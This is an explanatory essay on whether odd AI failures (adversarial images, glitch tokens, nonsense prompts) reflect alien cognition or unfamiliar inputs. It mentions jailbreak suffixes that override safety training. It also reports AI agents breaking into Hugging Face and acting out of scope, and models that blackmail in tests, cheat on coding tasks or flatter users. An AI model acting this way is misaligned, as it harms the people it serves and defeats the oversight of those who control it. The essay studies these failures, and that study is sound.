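# Do strange AI failures reveal alien cognition or only unfamiliar inputs?

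## The two readings and how to tell them apart

Neural networks, the learned programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest game-playing systems, sometimes fail in ways that no person would. Several of OpenAI's earlier language models could not repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" when asked. A computer search can find gibberish that a language model follows as if it were a plain instruction. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, loses to an encirclement that amateurs can see coming. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, describes how an opponent can lead KataGo to build a circular group of stones and then capture the group.

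People who study strange AI failures interpret them in two ways. On the alien reading, a strange failure reveals concepts or processing unlike any human's, which the system also uses when it succeeds. On the unfamiliar-input reading, the failure is an ordinary error on an input very different from the system's training data. Evidence can sometimes distinguish the two readings, but less clearly than people who hold either one tend to assume.

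### What a network learns, and from what

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers feed it examples, measure the error between each output and the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. The weights end up encoding whatever reduced the error, without anyone writing down what a cat looks like or what makes a Go position safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

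A system's training distribution is the range of inputs it was trained on and how often each kind appeared. For a language model, this is a huge body of text cut into tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols that the model handles as single units. Developers usually test a network on examples they held back from the same pool, so a good score shows that the network copes with the same kinds of input in the same proportions. The score doesn't show how the network handles other kinds of input, and the range of those is vast. Photographs of real scenes, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels.

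Some unfamiliar inputs come up in ordinary use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives the example of a user asking a model whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may have been rare in its training data. Adversarial inputs come instead from a deliberate search. Someone tries changes to an input, checks how each affects the system's output, and keeps those that push it toward a mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People could see no change, but a network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other attacks are visible, such as a pattern printed on a pair of glasses that led a face-recognition network to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of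 the time.

When weighing a failure as evidence, it matters where the input came from. A search through a huge number of inputs will find the ones that cause a system's worst failures, even if they are very rare, and nobody can search for human failures with the same access to the brain's workings. Researchers at first expected each adversarial input to fool only the network it was made for. But as Buckner recounts, they found that such inputs often transfer, meaning that they fool other networks too, even into giving the same wrong label.

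### The unfamiliar-input reading

Any system that learns from examples fits them best where they are plentiful and extrapolates where they are scarce. Nothing in training corrected the extrapolated answers, so they can take any form, including forms that look absurd to a person who knows that kind of input. On this view, the absurdity is not evidence of how the system handles everything else. A language model that garbles a token that rarely appeared in its training data is roughly like a reader faced with a word in an unknown script.

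The most worked-out argument in this spirit concerns hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. These "need not be mysterious", Kalai and colleagues write. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least

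2 × (its rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of step with real frequencies at that threshold. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and the authors argue that δ is small too after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore invent some. They even get a number out of this: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

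According to this argument, the causes of misclassification that statisticians have studied for decades also apply to language models. They include facts with no pattern behind them, models that fit poorly, problems too hard to compute, errors in the training data, and "distribution shift", meaning prompts that differ substantially from the training distribution. Unfamiliar input is only one of these causes. The proof doesn't depend on how the network represents anything, so the theorem shows that a model can err without having alien concepts, but not that it has none.

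### The alien reading and the three claims inside it

Holders of the alien reading start from the networks' successes. Training selects for good behaviour on ordinary inputs, but many different mechanisms could produce that behaviour, so it is weak evidence of which one a network has. The mechanisms produce different behaviour only on inputs unlike those covered by training. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", the source of the panda example, had already raised a similar concern. In a passage Buckner quotes, it compared such networks to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data".

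Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same idea to chatbots in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI systems have "strikingly inhuman psychologies" and that one has to watch them in strange, high-pressure situations to learn what they will pursue. Their analogy is that prehistoric people did a fairly good job of passing on their genes, and only the invention of contraception revealed how far human motives were from that goal.

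Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence concerns motives, and includes blackmail in a staged test, cheating on coding tasks and flattery of users. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that these behaviours are "distinctly human, not alien", and that odd conduct on exotic adversarial inputs shows little about future systems, which need not operate where inputs are chosen to make them fail. The first point seems right about blackmail and flattery, which have plenty of human precedent, but it doesn't explain a model that cannot repeat a word. The two camps also disagree about hallucination, which Yudkowsky and Soares count among the signs of an inhuman psychology and Kalai and colleagues liken to a student guessing in an exam.

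Part of the trouble is that "alien" covers at least three claims, and a system could satisfy any one of them without the others.

One reading is that the network's concepts differ from ours, so it sorts the world by properties that people do not perceive or have no idea of. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, includes a sweeping version of this claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a much more precise version for images. It traces adversarial examples to features (properties of the input that a network detects and uses) that predict the right label very well in ordinary data but are brittle and make no sense to people. Buckner compares this to a bird with an extra type of colour receptor, which sees real and vivid contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

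A system can work with the same material as a person but use a nonhuman procedure. A pocket calculator adds the same numbers as a schoolchild, but in binary. The essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* imagines a language model that learns from human texts and the texts of an extraterrestrial species, with no translations between them, and can nevertheless translate. The linguist Daniel Everett has demonstrated before an audience how to work out an unfamiliar language from scratch, and the essay concludes that the model's method would probably not resemble his.

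People and networks may also differ in which inputs they treat as alike. Every learner has to decide which old cases a new one belongs with, and the data alone never settle it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before some date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green", yet people expect the next one to be green. Buckner retells W. V. Quine's explanation that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that helped their ancestors survive. A network also has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalize from the same data in one way and not another, but evolution did not shape it. Pachocki's warning that we cannot assume AI generalizes from human principles "in a human-like manner" is also a claim about how AI generalizes, though it concerns values more than misread words.

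The claim about likeness is also fairly compatible with the unfamiliar-input reading, because a learner must place an unfamiliar input by its resemblance to something else. Even if the input is rare, the particular wrong answer may still show that the learner groups things differently from humans.

Training on human writing has been used to argue both that AI cognition differs from ours and that it resembles ours. In an interview excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says he thinks imitating internet text is so unlike evolution that it produces "a different kind of intelligence". Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects similarity because of the same training, along with what he sees as fairly similar learning processes. It is therefore better to look at the failures themselves.

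### Five tests

**Was the input rare in training?** If the unfamiliar-input reading is right, failures should cluster on inputs that were scarce in the training data, and the failure rate should rise as frequency falls, as with the birthdays. Frequent failures on common inputs would favour the alien reading. Rare failures support the unfamiliar-input reading only if the kind of input is unusual, and it may not be. One explanation of adversarial images, given in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), is that the alteration pushes them outside the range of natural inputs. But a toy experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, shows that such errors can also occur on familiar kinds of input. They trained a network on a million points to tell a sphere of radius 1 from a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in many dimensions.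 It made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet the boundary it had learned, an ellipsoid, passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one along most of its axes, so it had to misclassify some points on the spheres themselves. Those points belong to the training distribution but are very hard to hit by chance.

**Does a little data or a re-encoding fix it?** If the failure comes from a gap in experience, adding a modest number of the missing examples should fix it for good. On the alien reading, the fix should hold for the added examples, but close variants should still cause failures. Re-encoding means presenting the same content in another form. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Such a model receives the word in chunks like D/EEP/SEE/K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1,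 which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and reached the correct answer, 1. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues attribute the error more to a poor model than to an unfamiliar question. The case fits neither reading very well, because an input format that hides letters is certainly nonhuman, but DeepSeek-R1 could still count them.

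One test is whether a failure transfers to other systems. If networks pick up real regularities that people cannot see, other networks trained on similar data should pick them up too, and an input that exploits such a regularity should fool many networks. A failure caused by a gap in one system's training should stay with that system. But models can share gaps, for instance if they use the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or if their training text came from the same websites. So transfer is the strongest evidence of real regularities when the systems differ in both data and design. Buckner similarly proposes separating real features from by-products of a method by varying the method and checking whether the feature keeps appearing.

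**Is the same feature or procedure at work on ordinary inputs?** The alien reading depends heavily on the answer being yes, because it holds that the same machinery produces both failures and successes.

If a feature that causes strange failures also helps the network with ordinary inputs, removing it should lower ordinary performance. On the unfamiliar-input reading, removing it should have little effect, because ordinary inputs seldom involve the part that fails. According to Buckner, Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained on images without the brittle features resisted attack better but classified natural images less accurately. This doesn't settle whether the networks' cognition is alien, because a feature that helps with ordinary images may be no stranger than the texture of fur.

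**Do people fail alike under matched conditions?** The unfamiliar-input reading predicts that people will fail as AI systems do when the inputs are equally unfamiliar to them and the limits on time and possible answers are equally tight. The alien reading predicts that differences will remain even then. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) quotes the view that adversarial errors reveal "an astonishing difference" between human and machine processing, then asks whether researchers' methods of comparison produce some of that difference. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that people fall for camouflage and disguises. Slightly altered images may also fool people when time is short.

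Matching conditions for people and models is hard because people have no finite, recorded training distribution. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, instead measure unfamiliarity by how difficult people find the images. They used a dataset in which people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, under 65 combinations of distortion and strength. For each combination they converted accuracy to log-odds, subtracted the average for undistorted images, and divided by the spread of the undistorted scores. This puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale. Under the most difficult distortions people were only guessing, so there was little to compare. Under easier ones, people tended to miss the same images as each other, and overall no model came close to matching that agreement. Under mild distortion, however, several models' wrong labels agreed with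 people's about as often as other people's did. These results are some evidence that models and people really do use different features. But there were only four participants per combination, and a filtered photograph is much less strange than a string of gibberish.

### What turns on the answer

If strange failures come from unfamiliar inputs, the tester's job is mostly to find out what the training data contained, flag inputs that fall outside it, and add examples where the system is weak. Good results on held-out data then deserve a fair amount of trust for inputs within that range. They deserve less trust if the failures reflect alien cognition, because the mechanism behind the results may differ from human judgement on inputs that nobody thought to mark as unusual. The tester then has to search for failures deliberately or examine the network's internals. *Motivating the Rules of the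 Game for Adversarial Example Research* warns that learned systems may fail in ways that follow no historical pattern of human or even software failure, and that error rates on held-out data may not reveal these failures.

Who picks the inputs also matters. Barnett and colleagues have a point that in most settings no one is looking for a system's weak spots, but a Go opponent is, and so is anyone trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. For everyday use, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, advised people in 2024 to treat AI "like an alien person", a line that Willison reposted. That is a sensible habit, and people can adopt it without accepting either reading.

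The stakes are higher for systems that act on their own. According to Pachocki, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they kept to a limit against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. A tester who had checked only the limit on manipulation, and assumed that the agents would see the other limits as the same sort of thing, would have wrongly expected them to keep to those too.

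## Glitch tokens in language models

Glitch tokens are entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary that a language model misreads, misspells or cannot repeat. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". The problem began before the model processed the request, when the tokenizer cut the text into tokens and turned each one into a number. Researchers know more about the causes of these failures than about the causes of most other strange AI failures, because they can look the strings up on the web, count them in training text and inspect the numbers that represent them.

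### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

The simplest tokenizer gives every character its own number. fast.ai's tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) uses the example of a Shakespeare file with 65 different characters, where "hi there" becomes a list of eight numbers. Such lists get long, and longer lists take more computation to process. Most current tokenizers therefore use byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own numbers.

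Suppose the text used to build a tokenizer consists of the word "cat" six times and the word "car" three times. Byte-pair encoding starts from single letters and counts neighbouring pairs. "c" and "a" appear together nine times, "a" and "t" six times, and "a" and "r" three times. The most frequent pair becomes a new entry, "ca". Now "ca" and "t" appear together six times and "ca" and "r" three times, so the next merge creates "cat" and the one after it "car". The nine words, which took 27 tokens at first, now take nine. With real text, merging continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose beforehand, which was 50,257 entries for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. The tokenizer then splits any new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

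In this example, "ca" stays in the vocabulary but no longer appears as a separate token in the text, because every "ca" becomes part of "cat" or "car".

The model uses each token's number to look up its embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) that represents the token in the rest of the computation. The table starts random, and each time a token appears in the training text, training corrects its embedding a little. If a token never appears, no example corrects its embedding, and the model isn't trained to predict what comes after it. This can happen to a leftover like "ca". It can also happen because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that was very frequent in the first collection may be missing from the second.

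### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding the problem by accident. They were sorting token embeddings into clusters, partly in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so they looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading space is part of the token, because this tokenizer attaches a space to the word after it.) Many of these strings had embeddings unusually close to the average for the whole vocabulary.

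They found little through web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings and got a bewildering answer. When they asked it to repeat the strings, it reliably returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182" over many attempts. It stalled on most of the others. A version of GPT-3 called davinci-instruct-beta produced more text, including evasions, insults and misspellings. For " guiActiveUn", it produced "You are a banana" about as often as "You are not a robot".

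Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens with prompts of this kind and narrowed the failures down to 374. They called about 241 of them "merely confused", mostly pieces of familiar words such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". People complete clipped words in much the same way, so these cases hardly need an alien explanation. The other 133 or so, which they called "truly weird", still need explaining.

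They suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that these tokens had played very little part in training, so the model had never learned what to do with them. They had no good argument for why the tokens should cluster near the average. A likely reason is that embeddings start out small, and training moves the well-used ones but leaves the unused ones about where they began.

### Where the strings came from

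*SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology* traces several glitch tokens to their sources. "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", two entries in a vocabulary of about 50,000, are the names of Reddit users. Both posted on a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post, so their names appeared there repeatedly. Other strings came from the log files of games such as Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, or from the code behind an online shop. One family of Japanese tokens probably comes from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Text like this is repetitive enough for byte-pair encoding to turn a whole username into one entry, but a developer is likely to remove it when choosing better text to train the model on.

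One token, " practition", had no connection with games or shops, and Rumbelow and Watkins expected it to "probably remain a mystery". Lao Mein (2024) explained it in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* by counting tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. " practition" appears there 13 times, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneer", against 9,942 times for " practitioner" and 14,646 for " practitioners". Like "ca", it is a leftover that the tokenizer had to create to build the two full words and then almost never used by itself.

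Lao Mein's counts also suggest roughly how rare a token must be to cause trouble. "ortunately", with 14 appearances, behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2, and " volunte", with 34, did not. We would expect this sort of threshold if unfamiliar inputs cause the failures, but a few fragments are a small sample. "ertodd" appears 125 times in the same data, yet Rumbelow and Watkins list it among the weird tokens. Their list comes from later OpenAI models with different training text, so a count made for GPT-2 may not apply to those models.

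In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such tokens systematically. They first analysed the tokenizer to find entries that ordinary text can hardly produce. They then searched the model's weights for embeddings that resemble those of entries known to be unused, and finally asked the model to repeat the candidates to check that it fails. Across many models, they typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as undertrained, including leftover fragments like " practition".

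Two of Land and Bartolo's comparisons come close to testing the cause. GPT-2 and GPT-J split text into tokens in exactly the same way but were trained on different text, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the check in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Lao Mein's experiments fit that result. Given one of the Reddit names, GPT-2 continues with something like a Reddit post, which suggests that it had learned a little about where such names occur. Land and Bartolo also found few undertrained tokens in models whose developers had used the same data for the tokenizer and the model. So the string alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the failure, which also depends on the text the model was trained on.

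### Giving the model the same text in other tokens

If glitch tokens cause failures only because their embeddings are untrained, a model should handle the same string when it is split into well-trained tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models in October 2026, keeping the model weights and the text fixed and changing only the tokens that represented the text. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described an icon library.

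The first, obvious repair was to delete the merge that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller parts. For Llama-3.1-8B this repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. The damage occurred because longer words need the same merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without that merge, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model began to fail on an ordinary word.

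GlitchPatch instead replaces only the glitch token itself and searches for the best replacement in each case. The program lists ways to cover the same characters with normal tokens, and ranks them by how often the pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail in separate tests. It then tries up to eight candidates in full prompts. A candidate p for the glitch token g has to pass three basic tests, and gets the score

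U(g, p) = F/12 − 2 × R/P − 0.02 × A/8

where F is the number of 12 test prompts on which the model now succeeds after failing before, R is the number on which it now fails after succeeding before, P is the number on which it succeeded with the original token, and A is the number of tokens added. The program keeps the best candidate if its score is above 0.05 and the model also passes four further prompts. After that, a simple lookup swaps in the replacement whenever the glitch token turns up.

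This repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models, with a range of 80.50% to 91.04%. The share of the vocabulary that counted as glitch tokens fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. The method never touches normal tokens, so none got worse. The best of three rival methods, all of which need access to the model's internals, repaired 70.73%.

The benefit extended beyond the tests the search had targeted. When Tang and colleagues asked five of the models to copy whole sentences containing a glitch token, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 65.7%. The models also got slightly better at predicting the text after the token. The researchers then tested harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted, which matter because some nonsense prompts contain rare tokens. The share of unsafe answers to these requests fell from 23.4% to 6.1%.

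The models' weights stayed the same, so a model that described "fortawesome" as a game already had what it needed to give the right answer, and it did so once the string was split into tokens it had learned well. If the failure had come from a strange concept attached to the string, splitting the string differently should have made little difference. For most glitch tokens, then, the fault lies in one bad entry where text enters the model, which fits the unfamiliar-input reading. GlitchPatch does not establish that the entry was rare in training, because Tang and colleagues did not count training appearances. The evidence for that comes from Lao Mein and from Land and Bartolo.

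The need to search for a split that works suggests that one untrained embedding is not the only problem, since otherwise nearly any division into good pieces should help. When Tang and colleagues instead used a fixed rule on three of the models, such as undoing the last merge or splitting the token into single characters, they repaired only 32% to 54% of the failures. Around half of the failures remained even when the model received the string one character or byte at a time, with no limit on length. A person who can repeat "infrastructure" can usually repeat it however it is hyphenated, but for the model each way of splitting the word is a different input, and some work much better than others.

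That looks like a nonhuman way of reading, and it gives some support to the claim that the models' procedures are alien. It is less clear that it supports the claim that their concepts are alien. A string of single characters is also an unusual input for these models, since their tokenizers normally merge characters wherever they can.

### What stayed broken, and what counts as a glitch

About 15% of the glitch tokens resisted repair, and someone who holds the alien reading might look among them for strings that a model really does handle in an inhuman way. Tang and colleagues break down the unrepaired tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, which had 29,451 glitch tokens in total. Of that total, 5.00% could not be split any other way because each was already a single byte or another short unit, so the experiment provides no evidence about them. Another 7.50% had at least one alternative split but stayed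 broken. In most of these cases, the best alternative scored too low for the program to accept it. Lowering the minimum score to zero raised the repair rate from 87.50% to 90.23% but made behaviour less stable.

The repair rate also depended on the number of alternatives, at 85.4% for tokens with one to three and 98.7% for tokens with more than fifty. This suggests that many of the remaining failures survived because the search had few alternatives to try, but it doesn't prove it, since tokens with many alternatives are also likely to be longer and may differ in other ways. The repair figures alone can't rule out a few hundred strings that fail in every form, which would be interesting.

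There is also some doubt about what the 85% is a percentage of. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed at most 1% of a vocabulary as undertrained, and Tang and colleagues call 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary glitch tokens. The main reason is that they use a much broader definition. They test every entry, and a token counts as a glitch if the model fails any one of three tasks: repeating the string exactly, spelling it out, or counting its characters. As the DeepSeek example showed, models can get letters wrong in an ordinary word because tokens hide them. Stricter definitions give smaller numbers for the same model:

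| A token counts as a glitch if the model fails | Tokens in Llama-3.1-8B | Share of vocabulary | Repaired by GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| repetition | 11,733 | 9.1% | 81.81% |
| repetition or spelling | 16,579 | 12.9% | 83.47% |
| repetition, spelling or counting | 22,026 | 17.2% | 85.00% |

Tang and colleagues think the failures come mostly from particular tokens and not from a general weakness at counting, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test. This is only partly convincing, since short tokens are easier to count than long ones. But the repair result doesn't depend much on the choice of test, and its average over the ten models is still 82.24% for tokens that fail repetition.

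Even 9.1% is far above Land and Bartolo's figures. They only consider tokens whose embeddings look untrained, whereas a repetition test on the whole vocabulary also catches tokens like "ysics", which a model may have learned well but still complete into a full word. The test results therefore don't show that a sixth of Llama's vocabulary was missing from its training text.

A comparison with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same vocabulary, supports the same conclusion. The larger model fails the repetition test on 10,049 tokens, only 14% fewer than the smaller model. But the number of tokens that pass repetition and fail one of the other two tests drops by 43%, from 10,293 to 5,829. Assuming that Meta trained both models on much the same text, these other failures seem to depend a good deal on how capable the model is. Repetition failures decrease less, as one would expect if many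 of them come from gaps in the data.

### The " petertodd" token

Lack of training may explain why a model behaves erratically on certain tokens, but it less obviously explains why that behaviour would have a theme. *The ' petertodd' phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) describes asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat " petertodd" back "immediately!" The model replied by spelling out, letter by letter, "nothing is fair in this world of madness!" Poems and stories about " petertodd" were full of tyrants, demons and the end of the world, though some were cheerful.

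Watkins then asked the model 250 times per story which character was most closely related to " petertodd". For the Bible it named Satan 75 times, and the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist another 37 times. For Harry Potter it named Voldemort 89 times, and for Doctor Who it named the Master, the hero's great enemy, 151 times. Another GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, tended to connect the token with artificial intelligence. When Watkins asked what you get by crossing " petertodd" with language, about 35% of the answers mentioned AI, compared with about 4% for the invented name "petertogg" and 6% for " gmaxwell", a glitch token of similar origin.

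This is the best evidence that glitch tokens provide for the alien reading. A model that has not learned what a token means might produce noise, but here the same themes recurred across very different prompts, and the controls did not show the same link with AI. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* reports that some researchers and devotees go much further, claiming to have found "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" inside language models.

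Much of this has a more ordinary explanation. The token " petertodd" almost certainly comes from the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, and although it is rare, Lao Mein counted 29 appearances in the recreated GPT-2 data. Many outputs mention cryptocurrency, and Todd has been in a number of online arguments, so a model could have learned a weak association with technology and conflict and little else. This could also explain why the outputs are consistent across prompts. An embedding that has had little training is still a fixed list of numbers, and it has to be closer to some embeddings than to others. If it happens to be close to those of words like "antagonist" and "tyrant", the model will respond each time as if it had read a similar word.

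The theme varied between models as well. Asked the same questions about characters, text-davinci-003 chose the priest Melchizedek from the Bible, the helpful android Data from Star Trek and C-3PO from Star Wars. Just over half of the poems it wrote for Watkins about " petertodd" mentioned Leilan, a character from Puzzle & Dragons, whom they often described as a moon goddess. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* (Watkins, 2024) did find antagonistic associations in those two models, along with some clearly related to Bitcoin. But both models share GPT-3's vocabulary and learned from overlapping parts of the web, so they could easily have learned the same association from the same pages.

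OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT on 14 February 2023 was, by accident, a small version of the GlitchPatch experiment. Before the repair, ChatGPT wrote almost mystical poems about " petertodd". Afterwards, given the same text, it dropped the dark theme and wrote cheerful doggerel praising the Bitcoin developer. Watkins thinks the most likely reason is that the string now reached the model in three pieces, "pet", "erto" and "dd", from which it could infer the name.

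The theme itself may not have been very alien either. Satan, Voldemort and the Master are well-known villains in human culture, and grouping them together takes the human concept of a villain. The strange part was that a programmer's username led to this theme.

None of this explains why " gmaxwell", which comes from another Bitcoin developer, Greg Maxwell, and has a similar history, did not produce the talk of AI. Chance may explain the difference, because Watkins had well over a hundred glitch tokens to choose from and pursued the most striking one. A proper test would ask the same questions about many rare tokens and count how often a theme appears. Nobody can now run that test on the original models, because OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models in January 2024, as Watkins reported in *' petertodd''s last stand* (2024).

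### Newer models and the "see the below" case

Glitch tokens also appear in newer models than those in which people first noticed them. In June 2023, Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* linked to cases of GPT-4 reading " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". This token, too, probably comes from the Reddit counting forum, where a user called davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts. For GPT-5, Tang and colleagues cite Lennart Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), and for GPT-6 they cite a user's report of a token that repeated endlessly. They also tested several open models from 2026 and, using a broad definition, classified between 12% and 18% of the vocabulary in the Qwen and Gemma models as glitch tokens.

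They also cite a July 2026 case involving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but it seems to be a different kind of failure. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes Claude's response to a message consisting of "see the below" and, on a new line, a long dash. Claude wrote what looked like the rest of the user's message, such as a transcript of a conversation, rather than asking what it was supposed to see. When Hruss asked about the text, Claude insisted that the user had sent it. "See the math proof below" produced a proof, though not a good one.

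The effect was real, but users could not reproduce it reliably. One commenter got it about 70% of the time with a slightly different prompt. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website, then succeeded through the developer interface. Switching off the model's reasoning made the effect more frequent. Some users later found that they could no longer reproduce it on the website.

Every word in that message is common, so an untrained embedding is very unlikely to be the cause, and there is no reason to expect that splitting the words into different tokens would fix the problem. Hruss suggests that Claude was behaving like a base model, which is a language model that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it receives. A message that refers to something below and then stops is easy to treat as an unfinished document, and the most likely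 continuation is whatever the user was about to paste in.

Unfamiliar input can still explain this, but the unfamiliar part would have to be the message's format, since the tokens are familiar. Few people send an assistant half a message that ends in a dash. The case for alien cognition is stronger here than with "SolidGoldMagikarp", which involved a fault in a neglected part of the vocabulary. A person who received the same message would ask for the rest, but developers first train a language model to continue text, and Claude produces its ordinary answers in the same way, one token after another.

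Even so, the text was not purely that of a base model. Hruss noticed that the supposed user wrote in Claude's style, including its frequent use of the word "genuinely". Several commenters got conversations about mental illness or attempts to break Claude's rules, and one took this as a sign that the material came from a later, safety-related stage of training. Others got more varied results, and people may have been more likely to post disturbing results than ordinary ones such as recipes.

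## Nonsense prompts that language models obey

Language models can respond sensibly to nonsense prompts that a human reader couldn't understand, whereas glitch tokens make them fail at things any reader can do. Vicuna, an open chatbot model, answers a string that looks roughly like "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" much as it answers "Describe the star formation process". A program found that string by swapping tokens one at a time and keeping the swaps that made the desired answers more probable.

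Researchers have found that suffixes from such searches can override a model's safety training and also work on other models, as Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recount in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. Harmless prompts raise the same puzzle. On the alien reading, the strings belong to something like a private language that models picked up in training and people cannot see, while on the unfamiliar-input reading they are more like badly damaged human messages, from which the model recovers what it can.

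### Steering a model to a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, took 200 texts each from Wikipedia, news headlines and company emails. For each text, they searched for a string of 20 tokens that would make a chatbot produce it word for word. With the larger of two Vicuna models, the search succeeded for 71% of the Wikipedia sentences, 44% of the headlines and 35% of the emails. It succeeded less often with the larger of two LLaMA2 models, from Meta, at 30%, 13% and 13% respectively.

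The search worked much less often on longer targets. For the smaller Vicuna model, it succeeded on 91% of targets of up to ten tokens, but on fewer than 20% of those longer than 22. When the target was itself a random series of tokens, the success rate fell below 3%. So the strings mostly bring out sentences that the model was already fairly likely to produce, and don't give full control over it.

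The strings also had some recognisable content. One that contained "Wikipedia", "ranked" and "Ball official" produced a sentence about a former professional footballer. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "ipedia", although neither appeared in the target sentences, so the search seems to have used the model's knowledge of where such sentences usually occur. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens came from the target. The strings were slightly more orderly than random tokens and much less orderly than English, as measured by how well each token predicts the next.

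The nonsense prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful strings, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. English sentences usually withstand such changes better. But requiring word-for-word reproduction is a harsh test. One string counted as a failure because it produced a sentence about the second and final album of a different Russian band instead of the pop group Glukoza.

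### When two prompts count as equivalent

Most prompts have many good answers, so a better comparison looks at all the answers a prompt might get. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, treat a prompt as something that gives every possible answer a probability. Two prompts are functionally equivalent if they give every answer the same probability, whatever the prompts look like. To measure how far a prompt p is from the original prompt p\*, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

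KL(p\* ‖ p) = the average of [log P(answer given p\*) − log P(answer given p)], over answers drawn from p\*

Suppose a model can only answer A or B. Given the original prompt, it answers A 80% of the time and B 20%. Given a nonsense prompt, the split is 70% and 30%, and given a polite paraphrase it is 40% and 60%. With natural logarithms, the two divergences are

nonsense: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.107 − 0.081 = 0.026

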